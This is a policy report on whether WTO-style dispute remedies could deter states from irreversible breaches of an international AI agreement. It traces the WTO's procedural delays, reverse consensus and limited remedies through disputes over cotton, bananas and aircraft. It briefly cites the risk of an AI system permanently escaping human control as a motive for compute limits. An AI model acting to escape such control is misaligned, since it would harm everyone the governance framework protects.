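# Could WTO-Style Remedies Deter an Irreversible Breach of an AI Agreement?

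## How WTO enforcement works and what an AI agreement would ask of it

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the body through which most of the world's states agree on trade rules and settle disputes about them. In 1995 it replaced a looser arrangement under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Its members promise, among other things, to keep tariffs below agreed ceilings and not to discriminate between one another's goods. A member that thinks another has broken such a promise can bring a case before a court-like body, and if the loser ignores the ruling, the winner may eventually impose trade sanctions. Few other arrangements in international law work this way, so people who want enforceable international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes cite the WTO as a model.

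Trade negotiators designed WTO enforcement for breaches that a government can undo, such as an illegal tariff. An AI agreement would also have to prevent breaches that nobody could reverse, and it is an open question whether WTO-style sanctions could do that.

### From complaint to retaliation

Only governments can bring a case, so a company that has lost sales must persuade its own government to complain for it. The Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU), the treaty text that governs disputes between members, lets any member start the procedure if it believes another member's measure breaks the rules, according to the WTO's *Solución de controversias*. Suppose state A raises its steel tariff above the ceiling it promised, and state B, whose mills sell to A, objects.

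B must begin by asking A for consultations, which are talks between the two governments. The WTO says it prefers that the parties settle the dispute themselves, and they can keep talking at every later stage. If the talks fail, B can have a panel hear its complaint. The panel, usually three people but sometimes five, examines the facts and decides whether the tariff is consistent with A's obligations. Either side can appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal that can uphold, change or reverse the panel's findings, though it has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. The final report binds A once it is adopted by the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all WTO members.

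B wins rather little at this point. *Remedies and Compliance* (Vidigal 2022) explains that the adjudicators can find that the tariff breaks the rules, recommend that A bring it into conformity, and suggest how. They cannot compensate B for the steel sales its mills have already lost. A then has a "reasonable period of time" to comply, which the parties agree on or an arbitrator sets. A may use that time to replace the tariff with a licensing scheme that B regards as the same barrier under a new name. If so, the dispute goes to a compliance panel, whose findings either side may also appeal.

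B can turn to sanctions only if A is still in breach when the period ends. It may ask A to negotiate compensation, which at the WTO usually means lower tariffs on other goods while the breach lasts. If they cannot agree, B may ask the Dispute Settlement Body for permission to retaliate by suspending some of its own promises to A, usually by raising tariffs on A's exports. Retaliation must match the harm the breach is doing to B, it should normally stay within the same area of trade (goods for goods, for example), and it must end once A complies. Vidigal finds that complainants seldom retaliate even when they have permission. They go to the WTO to have a barrier removed, and the threat of retaliation is useful to them mainly for that purpose.

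### Reverse consensus

The WTO's official text of the DSU makes consensus the ordinary rule for decisions of the Dispute Settlement Body. A footnote (in the Parliament of Australia's copy) defines consensus as no member present formally objecting. The same rule applied to rulings under GATT, so a losing state could block the ruling against it.

The DSU reverses the usual consensus rule at the points where a losing state would most like to object. The Dispute Settlement Body sets up the panel, adopts the report and authorises retaliation unless all the members present agree not to. The WTO calls this "reverse consensus". To stop a ruling, the losing state would have to persuade every other member, including the one that won the case, so in practice the decisions are automatic.

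At the WTO, the adjudicators also judge whether the losing state has complied, and that state cannot block the steps that follow. Other international courts have nothing comparable. If a state ignores a judgment of the International Court of Justice, Vidigal notes, the injured state can go to the United Nations Security Council, which may not act and where any of the five permanent members can veto action. A committee of government ministers oversees compliance with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Nuclear governance, a common analogy for AI, has the same weakness. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) observe in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that the International Atomic Energy Agency refers violations to the Security Council, a process they call highly politicised.

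The WTO also claims that reverse consensus keeps the political weight of the parties from affecting outcomes. That is a fair description of how rulings pass, but it is less true of retaliation, because a small economy that puts tariffs on a large one may hurt its own buyers more than it hurts the violator. Appointing Appellate Body members still requires ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until too few members remained to hear a case. WTO members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can now prevent the automatic vote by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

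WTO members gave up the right to impose sanctions unilaterally in return for automatic ones. Rachel Brewster's *The Remedy Gap* (2011) traces this bargain to the negotiations that created the WTO. The United States wanted a system that could credibly threaten sanctions. The European Communities and Japan wanted above all to stop the United States from continuing to punish trading partners on its own judgment. The compromise allowed sanctions, but only after the multilateral process had finished. Until then, an injured member has no lawful way to retaliate, however plain the breach. Brewster calls this interval the "remedy gap."

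### What an AI agreement might forbid

No treaty now limits how capable an AI system a state may build. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, point out that the principles international bodies have adopted are non-binding and include no procedure for settling disputes. Among the strictest of the detailed proposals for a limit is a draft from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose regulating training, the computation-heavy process that produces an AI model, by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. They would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between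 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum, so the ban would immediately rule out training runs of a size already being done.

A limit on computation would not stay effective for long by itself. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year, so they would also restrict research into such algorithms. Together these rules amount to a halt, possibly for decades, until researchers can show that more powerful systems are safe. A milder agreement might set a pause of fixed length, which a state would break by continuing development while the others paused. A state could breach either kind of agreement secretly, for example with an undeclared training run, or openly, for example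 by announcing that it no longer considers itself bound.

A state might be tempted to do this to reach a *decisive capability*, meaning an AI capability that would give its holder a lasting advantage that others could not reverse. Scher and colleagues describe something similar when they write that a superintelligence under someone's control might bring "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power". People disagree about whether any AI system would give its holder such an advantage. For deterrence, a government's belief in the advantage matters more than whether it is real, since a government that believes in it will take risks to get there first.

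*Irreversible harm* here means harm that no later ruling, payment or change of policy can put right. One example would be a rival gaining a decisive capability, because the states left behind could not recover their position by winning a case. Another would be the outcome Scher and colleagues fear most, in which an AI system permanently escapes human control. Loss of control would harm the violator along with everyone else, so a government that took the danger seriously would have a strong reason to hold back even without sanctions. Sanctions have to deter a government that expects to keep control of its system and leave its rivals behind.

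### Deterring a breach and ending one

A sanction can discourage a government from starting a breach, or it can persuade a government already in breach to stop. Before imposing the steel tariff, A's ministers weigh all the gains they expect over its life against all the costs. Some years later, when the WTO has ruled against them and retaliation is on the way, they already have the gains of the earlier years, and the WTO will not take those back. They now weigh only the gains from further years of the tariff against the costs of further years of retaliation. A sanction may therefore be large enough to make them withdraw an old tariff, yet have been far too small or too distant to stop them imposing it.

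The WTO's rules mainly serve to end breaches. Brewster explains that a system meant to deter every violation would set the sanction equal to the violator's expected gain, but the negotiators tied it to the complaining state's injury. She compares the result to contract law, in which a party that breaks a promise typically owes the other side for the loss the breach caused. Vidigal similarly describes the purpose of trade remedies as giving the parties an objective basis for renegotiating their relations and keeping a dispute from turning into uncontrolled rounds of retaliation.

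This works fairly well for trade because most trade breaches benefit the violator only while they last. The tariff protects A's steelmakers until A removes it, and then B's mills can sell again. B is harmed by the years of lost sales, but the trading relationship can still be repaired.

A forbidden training run may benefit a state differently than a tariff does. Once the run finishes, the state has a trained model, and an order to stop training comes too late. The state can comply by halting all its runs and still keep the model it broke the agreement to get. Some breaches would be different (a refusal to admit inspectors looks much more like a tariff). But against a breach like the training run, a remedy that only induces compliance does very little, so the agreement has to rely on deterrence.

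### Trade measures in proposals for AI rules

Several authors have suggested using trade to enforce rules on AI, and Trager and colleagues offer the fullest scheme. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, as meeting minimum standards for overseeing AI. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. The scheme is partly modelled on civil aviation, where the American regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's safety oversight falls short of international standards.

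The most interesting part of the proposal by Trager and colleagues addresses states' reluctance to punish. Sanctions usually suffer from free-riding, since each state would like others to bear the cost. Under the proposal, a state could keep its own certificate only if its domestic law already contained the trade restrictions. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to make the political effort to change its rules. This somewhat resembles the WTO's reverse consensus, but the default is set in national law. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could unravel if a key state or a few large markets left. For a race between states, the more important limit is that the scheme covers only civilian AI. It leaves out systems built under direct state authority for military or intelligence use, and a government seeking a decisive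 capability might well choose to develop it there.

Trager and colleagues think that WTO law, on its face, permits trade restrictions of this sort, because the treaties make exceptions for safety and national security. Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, examine the same problem from the side of states that impose sanctions alone or in groups. They regard unilateral economic sanctions as probably the main deterrent now in use against abuses of AI, and give the example of the American sanctions of July 2020 on Chinese officials and organisations accused of using AI for racial profiling. They ask what WTO law allows a sanctioning state to do, which is a separate question from whether the WTO's own remedies could deter a violator.

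More recent proposals borrow from the institutions of trade law. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese research institutes drafted with contributors from several countries, treats the WTO, like the nuclear, climate and health regimes, as a source of lessons. It looks to WTO dispute settlement for ways to make AI dispute resolution "transparent, impartial, and enforceable". The passage praises the WTO's binding rulings but does not discuss what a winning state receives. Kushe and Mugdha doubt that a global AI treaty is possible and would write binding AI commitments into free trade agreements between smaller groups of states. They report that, by the WTO's count, only 2 per cent of regional trade and digital economy agreements contained any explicit AI provision in October 2025, and most such clauses promise only best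 efforts.

Putting AI rules in a free-trade agreement would probably not avoid the limits of the WTO's remedies. Vidigal finds much the same forward-looking system in virtually every trade agreement between states. Unless the negotiators wrote something different, an AI chapter would probably provide for a ruling, a period for compliance and then retaliation scaled to the injury.

No published study seems to have examined how these remedy rules would perform against a state racing for a decisive AI capability. The comparison in the following sections is therefore original to this report, and it combines evidence about trade disputes with estimates about AI by quite different authors.

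There are three tests for each remedy: whether the sanction arrives before the violator gains the capability it seeks, whether it covers the violator's gain, including anything gained before a ruling, and whether the harm can still be undone when the sanction comes. In an ordinary trade dispute the harm can mostly be undone, so a slow and modest sanction is tolerable. When the harm can't be undone, the other two tests become much harder to pass. A late sanction can also be too small, because a state that already holds a decisive capability may be able to withstand a sanction that would have hurt it badly a year earlier.

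## Adding up the time from complaint to retaliation

A WTO member must complete every stage of the dispute procedure before it can lawfully retaliate. The DSU sets deadlines for most stages, but panels and the Appellate Body have missed nearly all of theirs. *Cracks in the 'Crown Jewel'* (Raghu Ram, 2018) compares the treaty deadlines with the actual dates of disputes from 1995 to June 2018. One of the 27 panels in the 2005–2009 group finished on time, and none of the 23 in the 2015–2018 group did. A late panel must send the Dispute Settlement Body its reasons and a new estimate in writing, but it faces no penalty.

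The available studies measure different periods. Brewster counted from the day the Dispute Settlement Body establishes a panel to the day it adopts the final report. Pauwelyn and Zhang (2018), in *Busier than Ever?*, started later, when the panel's members have been chosen, and stopped earlier, when the WTO circulates the report to all governments. Choosing the members took about four months on average in 2016–2018, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable. Raghu Ram counted how many days each stage ran past its deadline, and for appeals the table below adds those days to the deadline.

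| Stage | Treaty deadline | Observed time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days, after which the complainant may request a panel | 210 days from the request for consultations until the panel has its members, 2016–2018 | Pauwelyn and Zhang |
| Panel without appeal | 9 months from establishment to adoption | 17.0 months, 2005–2009 (9 cases) | Brewster |
| Appeal alone | 60 days, 90 at most | 94 days, 2005–2009; 214 days, 2015–2018 | Raghu Ram |
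| Panel with appeal | 12 months from establishment to adoption | 24.9 months, 2005–2009 (13 cases) | Brewster |
| Reasonable period of time | Typically no more than 15 months | 10 months in the meat-labelling dispute described below | Raghu Ram |
| Compliance panel without appeal | 90 days to circulate the report | 9.5 months, 2005–2009 (2 cases) | Brewster |
| Compliance panel with appeal | About 6 months | 16.2 months, 2005–2009 (11 cases) | Brewster |
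| Arbitration on the level of retaliation | 60 days after the reasonable period of time ends | Median award about 21 months after the period ended (13 awards) | Raghu Ram |

The last row overstates how slow the arbitrators are. The sixty days start when the reasonable period of time ends, even if nobody has asked for arbitration yet, and most complainants wait for a compliance panel before asking. The 21 months include that wait, and Raghu Ram cautions that this makes it impossible to calculate the arbitrators' own delay properly.

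### The 58-month sum

Suppose the losing state appeals whenever it can and disputes whether it has complied. The figures for 2005–2009 then add up like this:

2 (consultations) + 24.9 (panel and appeal) + 15 (reasonable period of time) + 16.2 (compliance panel and appeal) = 58.1 months

That is almost five years, and the arbitration on the level of retaliation still has to follow. The same sum with Brewster's averages for 1995–1999 is shorter, at 41.5 months, because panels with an appeal then took 16.7 months (42 cases) and compliance panels with an appeal took 7.8 (only 2 cases). The differences between her three five-year periods are statistically significant at the 1 per cent level for every type of proceeding.

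The sum adds averages from different sets of disputes, 13 for the 24.9 months and 11 for the 16.2, so it doesn't describe any actual case. Disputes that reach a compliance panel are probably the more bitter ones, and their first panels may well have taken longer than average. Brewster's data also omit disputes still running when she collected them, which will tend to be the slow ones. Both problems make the sum too low. On the other hand, the 15 months used for the reasonable period of time is closer to a ceiling than an average. A few of the 11 compliance cases were second rounds in old disputes, but leaving them out only lowers the 16.2 months to 16.0. The sum also counts from when one state complains, which may be long after the other state broke the rule.

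Most violators comply or settle before a dispute reaches the retaliation stage. Raghu Ram examined 188 original panels but only 37 compliance panels and 13 retaliation arbitrations. The 58 months is roughly the delay a violator can get by using every stage. A government planning a breach would care about that figure, since it can decide for itself whether to appeal and whether to dispute compliance.

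If everyone met the deadlines, the same stages would take 2, 12 and 15 months, plus about 6 for the compliance panel and its appeal, or about 35 months in total. So the treaty's own deadlines account for about three-fifths of the 58 months, and missed deadlines account for the other 23. Better staffing and stricter judges could remove only those 23 months. Based on the average times with and without an appeal, appeals account for nearly 15 of the 58 months, although some of that difference must arise because harder cases are more likely to be appealed.

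Proceedings then became even slower. Pauwelyn and Zhang give averages for periods that begin in 2015 or later and end in April 2018. It took 210 days to get from the request for consultations to a panel with members, 659 days for the panel to circulate its report, 257 days for an appeal and 496 days for a compliance panel. They allow a loser 60 days to decide whether to appeal. With the same 15 months for compliance and appeals of both panel reports, these figures add up to about 81 months, nearly seven years, before the retaliation arbitration. This sum is rougher than the first, since the averages cover slightly different periods and the 60 days are an assumption. But it suggests that 58 months was a cautious estimate even while the Appellate Body was still working.

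### How actual disputes compare

The best-known long case is Brazil's complaint about American cotton subsidies, *US – Upland Cotton*. By Brewster's dates, the panel's members were in place on 19 May 2003 and the Dispute Settlement Body authorised retaliation on 19 November 2009. That is six and a half years, not counting the consultations or the selection of the panel. More than four of those years came after the United States had lost and run out of time to comply. Raghu Ram's dates put the Appellate Body's report in March 2005, less than two years after the panel began, and the end of the compliance period in July 2005. The arbitrators did not issue their awards on the level of retaliation until 31 August 2009. The WTO's agreement on subsidies sets shorter deadlines for cases of this type, but the panel seems not to have applied them.

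Two later cases against the United States also took longer than the 58-month sum. In May 2015 Canada complained to the other members that its dispute over American country-of-origin labels for meat had taken five and a half years to reach the retaliation stage. The award followed that December. Mexico's dispute over American tuna-labelling rules ran from April 2009, when the Dispute Settlement Body established the panel, to an award in April 2017. Choosing the panel's members took 238 days. Without the 13 months of arbitration on the level of retaliation, which the sum leaves out, the case still took nearly seven years.

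Korea's complaint about American duties on washing machines shows a smaller delay, in setting the compliance period. Members adopted the ruling in September 2016, and an arbitrator had 90 days from adoption to decide how long the United States should have to comply. The award took 183 days. For half a year Korea did not know the deadline for compliance, though the delay does not lengthen the total, because the compliance period usually runs from the day of adoption.

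The disputes over aircraft subsidies, in which the United States and the European Union each accused the other of illegally supporting its manufacturer, took much longer than the sum. The United States asked for consultations about Airbus in October 2004. The compliance panel began work in April 2012 and circulated its report in September 2016. The appeal from that report ended in May 2018, more than thirteen and a half years after the first request, and the arbitration on retaliation was still to come. In the case about Boeing, the European side asked for a panel in January 2006 and got the compliance panel's report in June 2017.

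Raghu Ram gives separate averages without the aircraft cases, and Pauwelyn and Zhang call them outliers. Setting them apart makes sense when estimating the length of an ordinary trade dispute, but a dispute over an AI breach might resemble them more than the ordinary cases. It would set two very large powers against each other over an industry both regard as strategic, and much of the evidence would be technical and confidential. Anyone designing an AI agreement should treat the aircraft cases as a warning about what happens when two such parties litigate to the end.

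### Why the stages take so long

Panels have to give reasons when they are late, and Raghu Ram sorted those reasons by period. The most common reason was complexity in both 2000–2004 and 2005–2009, a timetable settled with the parties in 2010–2014, and a shortage of staff in 2015–2018. The notices are often vaguely worded, and Raghu Ram advises readers to take the counts "with a handful of salt".

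But disputes have become more complex. According to Pauwelyn and Zhang, a request for consultations contained an average of 8 distinct claims in 1995–2000 and 23 in 2009–2013. The number of exhibits per dispute rose from 94 in the WTO's first five years to about 300 in 2009–2014, even excluding the aircraft cases. Disputes about science are especially demanding because panels must choose and consult outside experts. The panel on European restrictions on genetically modified crops took more than two and a half years, and its chairman estimated that the reports had taken seven or eight years of professional staff time. A panel asked whether a government had secretly trained a forbidden AI model would probably need experts too, and would have to argue with the government about access to the evidence.

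Because staff were short, cases also began to wait in a queue. The panel on Korea's complaint about American duties on its steel pipe had its members by July 2015, but the WTO's Secretariat, which supplies the lawyers who assist panels, told Korea that work would not start until the end of 2016. Korea estimated its companies' losses at US$10 million a month. In a 2017 appeal over Indonesian import licences, the parties filed all their briefs within 22 days, but the hearing came more than five months later. The Appellate Body then finished its report in 72 days.

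A lack of money does not explain this well. Pauwelyn and Zhang count 37 staff in the Secretariat's three legal divisions in 2000 and 83 in 2017. New disputes fell from an average of 37 a year in the first five years to about 16 a year in the five years to 2017, yet each case took longer. This was partly because governments settled less often. About 46 per cent of disputes went on to a panel in 1995–1999, and 75 per cent did in 2012–2016.

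The violator can also slow a case on purpose. Brewster argues that much of a case's complexity comes from the parties, because a respondent can raise more defences and file more documents, and faces no added penalty for the delay. She quotes two trade lawyers, Gary Horlick and Judith Coleman, who had heard lawyers for WTO members openly admit to taking every delay available. Respondents can also claim compliance without changing anything. After losing a case about online gambling, the United States told the WTO that it now complied, citing a letter that restated the legal position it had argued in the case. The complainant must then go through a compliance panel to refute such a claim.

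Brewster thinks that states learned these methods from one another. The European Communities made the first request for a compliance panel in December 1998, in a dispute with Ecuador over bananas, though panels had already issued 18 other reports. Within a year the Dispute Settlement Body had set up four more compliance panels. Whether the share of compliance rulings that went to appeal rose over time depends on where the periods begin. It was 40 per cent in 1995–1999 and 80 per cent in 2005–2009, but when Brewster starts counting from the European request, it was 70 per cent in the first five years and 67 per cent in the second. The proceedings grew longer on either count. Counting from the European request, appealed cases went from 10.8 to 16.0 months.

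None of this proves that delay is usually deliberate. Brewster says that governments often negotiate in good faith, and complainants cause delays too. In a dispute over European duties on biodiesel, for example, the panel stopped work for 186 days because Indonesia, the complainant, asked it to. It is impossible to tell from the averages whether a respondent was stalling or the panel was slow. Still, any respondent can stall, and a government racing for a decisive capability would want to much more than a government protecting its steelmakers.

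### The unresolved order of compliance review and retaliation

Part of the delay comes from a drafting mistake in the DSU. Article 21.5 gives a compliance panel 90 days to decide whether the losing party has complied, but Article 22.6 requires arbitration on the level of retaliation to finish within 60 days of the end of the compliance period. A compliance review followed by arbitration cannot fit within those limits, and the text does not settle which should come first. Trade lawyers call this the sequencing problem.

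The order of retaliation and compliance review makes a large difference to the violator. If retaliation comes first, the complainant can impose sanctions within a few months of the compliance deadline, and the violator has to argue about compliance while under sanctions. If the compliance review comes first, the violator faces no sanctions until that review and any appeal are over.

The bananas dispute shows both routes. The European Communities' compliance period ended on 1 January 1999. The United States went straight to arbitration on retaliation and received an award 98 days later, on 9 April. Ecuador went through a compliance panel first and received its award on 24 March 2000, nearly fifteen months after the same deadline. Going through the panel first does not explain the whole difference, because the panel reported within three months and nearly a year then passed before the award.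 But no other complainant in Raghu Ram's list received an award as quickly as the United States did in that case.

Reviewing compliance before authorizing retaliation has since become normal practice, although members have not amended the treaty to require it. Brewster reports that the legal scholar Petros Mavroidis thought the two articles, read together, already implied this order. Canada proposed an amendment in 1999 that would have made it explicit. Members negotiated over the point for more than a decade without agreeing, and it was still unresolved when Raghu Ram wrote in 2018. Instead, the parties to individual disputes make their own agreements, in which the complainant typically keeps its right to ask for retaliation but waits until the compliance proceedings are over. This is fair to a government that has honestly tried to comply, since it does not face sanctions before anyone has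 checked, but it also gives a government that has not tried about 16 more months, based on the 2005–2009 average.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

These figures all come from a period when the Appellate Body could decide cases. Since December 2019, a losing state has been able to block a ruling by appealing it, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". Pauwelyn and Zhang had warned of this in April 2018.

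At the averages for 2016–2018, a panel report reaches the members nearly two and a half years after the complaint. If the losing state then appeals, the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt the report, and the compliance period, which starts on adoption, never begins. Without a compliance period there is no compliance panel and no arbitration on retaliation, so there is no total time to calculate. A state that accepts the first ruling can still block retaliation later by appealing the compliance panel's report.

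Such an appeal does have a drawback, since other governments can still read the panel's public report. But even when appeals led to a judgment and governments risked losing again, they appealed against 68 per cent of panel reports. A government determined to keep its measure seems unlikely to hold back now that it can appeal without that risk. Some members have agreed on a substitute for appeals, but it helps only in disputes between governments that have joined.

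Reviving the Appellate Body would take a consensus of WTO members. The WTO's highest decision-making body, the ministerial conference, last met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. Many governments hoped the meeting would at least start a process of reform, but it ended without a declaration or a work plan (Junio 2026, *MC14 in Yaoundé*). The conference chair said the ministers had run out of time.

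The immediate cause was a disagreement over customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as streamed films and software, not dispute settlement. The United States wanted a longer extension of the ban on these duties, Brazil and Turkey blocked it, and the United States then refused to endorse the text on reform. Spisak (2026), in *WTO reform after Yaoundé*, argues that the disagreement went deeper. The European Union called for reform of dispute settlement and China for a fully functioning system, but the United States mainly objected to the rule that members must treat all trading partners equally. India opposed a substantive work plan because it feared that reform would weaken decision-making by consensus. The text was one page of aspirations about decision-making, development, fair competition and "foundational issues", so even unanimous endorsement would not have filled any seats on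 the Appellate Body.

Work on the unfinished package went back to WTO headquarters in Geneva, where the next step was a General Council meeting in May 2026. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said after the conference that the WTO would have only a "limited role" in future trade governance. Ministers are due to meet again in 2028.

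## Finding what the remedy leaves out

Even if the Appellate Body could still hear appeals and a complainant waited out every stage, the sanction would cover only part of the harm, because of two limits. Under the *prospective* limit, retaliation excludes harm done before the compliance deadline. Under the *conditional* limit, the complainant cannot retaliate once the violator has withdrawn the offending measure. Trade lawyers often call the whole system "prospective", but only the conditional limit is plainly in the treaty, and it matters far more to a government deciding whether to break a rule.

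### What the articles require

Under Article 3.7 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU), if the parties cannot agree on a solution, the first objective is usually to have the offending measure withdrawn. Compensation is only for cases where immediate withdrawal is impracticable, and retaliation is the last resort. Panels recommend compliance under Article 19.1, which contains no reference to payment. Article 21.3 provides for a reasonable period of time for compliance, and the DSU contains no penalty for keeping the measure in force until that period ends.

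Article 22 makes WTO remedies conditional on continued noncompliance. Under Article 22.1, compensation and retaliation are temporary measures, available only if the losing state has not complied within the reasonable period, and compensation is voluntary. Under Article 22.8, retaliation must end once that state removes the measure, offers another solution to the harm, or settles with the complainant. A state that complies on the last day of the period therefore owes nothing for the earlier years of the breach.

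The prospective limit is much harder to find in the text. Article 22.4 requires retaliation to be equivalent to the "nullification or impairment", the treaty's term for the damage to the complainant's benefits, but it gives no date from which to count that damage. Brewster argues that the phrase could cover past as well as current harm, and that this is arguably the more natural reading. Retaliation would still be conditional, since it would stop when the violator complied. She thinks the conditional limit has influenced how arbitrators read the article by focusing them on the current violation rather than earlier ones. The usual reading is defensible, though, because Article 22.1 ties retaliation to a failure to comply in time, which could imply that only harm from that failure should count.

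The steel tariff from the first section shows how much each limit matters. Suppose it costs B's mills US$100 million a year (an invented figure) and A imposes it on the day B complains. The dispute then takes the 58.1 months calculated earlier, and the last 16.2 of those months fall after the compliance deadline. The table shows how much harm B's retaliation could cover under different rules.

| Rule | A withdraws the tariff just before retaliation begins | A keeps the tariff |
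|---|---|---|
| Both limits (present practice) | Nothing | US$100 million a year from then on |
| Conditional limit only (Brewster's reading) | Nothing | US$484 million for the past, plus US$100 million a year |
| Prospective limit only, counting from the deadline | US$135 million | US$135 million, plus US$100 million a year |
| Neither limit | US$484 million | US$484 million, plus US$100 million a year |

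Under Brewster's reading, A would pay much more for holding out but still nothing if it withdrew the tariff in time. So an AI agreement that dropped only the prospective limit would gain little deterrence against a state that planned to comply at the last moment. Brewster herself concludes that the conditional limit prevents the WTO's formal sanctions from deterring a breach, because the violator can always cancel them by complying at the end.

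### Bananas and cotton

Arbitrators applied the prospective limit in Ecuador's dispute with the European Communities over rules on importing bananas. In March 2000 they decided that Ecuador could retaliate only for injuries after the Europeans had failed to comply with the ruling, not for injuries from the start of the violation. Agence Europe's *WTO authorises Ecuador to impose sanctions on the EU over bananas* (2000), citing unnamed diplomats, reported that the arbitrators had cut Ecuador's request from US$450 million to US$201.6 million. That cut doesn't measure Ecuador's losses in the excluded years, because arbitrators also check the complainant's estimate of its current losses.

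The practice has a few exceptions, such as GATT panels that recommended refunds of illegal duties and a WTO ruling on an Australian subsidy to a leather producer. WTO members generally criticized the leather ruling, and according to Brewster, no arbitrators have followed it.

The conditional limit decided part of the American cotton dispute. One of the illegal subsidies, known as Step 2, favoured American cotton over imported cotton. The United States had until 1 July 2005 to end it but kept it running until the end of July 2006. Brazil asked to retaliate once, by US$350 million, for the payments made in those thirteen months. All of that harm came after the deadline, so the prospective limit did not bar Brazil's request.

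The arbitrators still refused, on the grounds that no WTO body had found the late payments to be a failure to comply and that there was no continuing failure (quoted in White & Case 2009). No body had made that finding because Congress repealed Step 2 before the compliance panel existed, and the panel then declined to rule on it. Brazil had asked for retaliation in July 2005, while the payments were still going out, but the arbitration was on hold during the compliance review. By the time it resumed, American lawyers could argue that Step 2 no longer existed and was not properly a subject of the arbitration (statement from the Office of the US Trade Representative, USTR).

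Brazil replied that Article 22.8 governs how long retaliation may last, not whether it may start. The arbitrators rejected the distinction. Their reading fits the text well enough, but it let the United States miss the deadline by more than a year without any sanction for that programme. Some trade lawyers use the term "three-year free pass" for this freedom to breach and then withdraw the measure.

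The arbitrators did allow Brazil to retaliate over some other cotton subsidies that the United States said had expired with the 2002 farm legislation, because Congress had re-enacted essentially the same programmes in 2008. By the same reasoning, a state that halted a forbidden training run and resumed it under a new name would still be open to retaliation.

The cotton award also left out harm to everyone except Brazil. The arbitrators estimated that these re-enacted subsidies cost cotton producers outside the United States US$2.905 billion. Brazil argued that its retaliation should reflect that worldwide effect, but the arbitrators allowed it US$147.3 million a year, based on its 5.1 per cent share of cotton production outside the United States. About 95 per cent of the estimated harm therefore brought no sanction. Other producing countries could have brought their own cases, but each would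 have needed its own ruling. In an AI agreement with the same rule, a breach that endangered every party would bring a full response only if every party litigated.

### When the breach is already over

The conditional limit has its most extreme effect when an act is finished before anyone can rule on it. The clearest example is a 1992 GATT dispute over electronic toll equipment for the city of Trondheim. Before the panel ruled, Norway had already awarded the contract to a Norwegian company without opening it to competition. The United States won its complaint, but the panel declined to recommend that Norway undo the award. It reasoned that GATT panels did not customarily make such recommendations, and that annulling the contract might waste resources and harm third parties.

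The panel could still tell Norway to follow the rules in later purchases. That was some use to American companies hoping to sell toll equipment elsewhere in Norway, but the company that had lost its chance in Trondheim received nothing. Brewster notes that the WTO's rules have the same effect, because complainants cannot retaliate over a government purchase or a paid-out subsidy once the violator has withdrawn the measure, even if its effects continue.

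A state that completed a prohibited training run would keep its model, much as Norway kept its contract. Negotiators could partly avoid this by prohibiting states from possessing or using such a model, as well as from training it. Keeping the model would then be a continuing breach, and a conditional sanction would last until the state gave the model up. That would work only if other states could still enforce the sanction against a state that had the model, and could check that it had not kept a copy.

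The American company could probably have made up for a lost contract with other business, or with money if anyone had paid it, but a state whose rival has gained a decisive capability has no such substitute. So the panel's worry about disproportionate remedies seems sensible for toll equipment but would be a poor reason to leave a forbidden AI system in place.

### The wider duty to repair harm

States that break international law outside the trade system owe more than the WTO remedy requires. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, has set out the general rules in its articles on state responsibility. Vidigal's 2022 chapter explains that the violator must stop the unlawful conduct (cessation) and make good the injury it caused (reparation). Reparation can mean restitution, such as returning seized property; compensation for losses; or satisfaction, in which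 a court's public record of the wrong may itself be the remedy.

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held in the *Chorzów Factory* case that reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". Ending the breach is not enough to meet that standard. Under the general rules, the United States would have owed Brazil reparation for thirteen months of late cotton payments even after the repeal, if Brazil could show its losses.

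States can agree on narrower remedies among themselves, and the WTO's members did. Vidigal explains that a court's power to grant remedies depends closely on the treaty that created it. When that treaty is vague, judges fill the gaps from general international law. The DSU leaves them little room for this, because Article 19.1 provides for no reparation and Article 19.2 forbids panels from adding to members' rights. Under Article 23, members seeking redress must follow the DSU's procedures. "Compensation" also has a different meaning in the DSU, where it is a voluntary and temporary arrangement until the violator complies.

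Negotiators who copied the WTO's DSU into an AI agreement would probably give up the duty of full reparation, so a state racing for a decisive capability would prefer the copied rules. If the negotiators instead gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes and wrote no rules on remedies, the duty would probably still apply, because the court has held that it needs no separate permission to consider remedies once it has jurisdiction.

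But general international law would not solve the problem by itself. *Chorzów Factory* requires reparation only "as far as possible," which implies that some consequences cannot be repaired. A court might order a state to delete a model or pay for the harm, but it could not restore a military balance that had already shifted, and it would have trouble collecting from a state that no longer feared the others. The duty to repair could still discourage a government that was unsure whether its training run would succeed, since it would owe something even if the run failed.

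### How the practice became the rule

The WTO's founders inherited this system from the GATT, whose text did not clearly require it. *Not So Member-driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) traces it to the 1950s and 1960s. The GATT of 1947 allowed its members, acting together, to authorise an injured state to suspend concessions if they considered the circumstances "serious enough", even if the violator had not disobeyed an earlier ruling. Clair Wilcox, who chaired the negotiations, wrote in 1949 that the purpose of suspension was to restore the balance of benefits between the parties, though he expected it to work as a penalty in practice.

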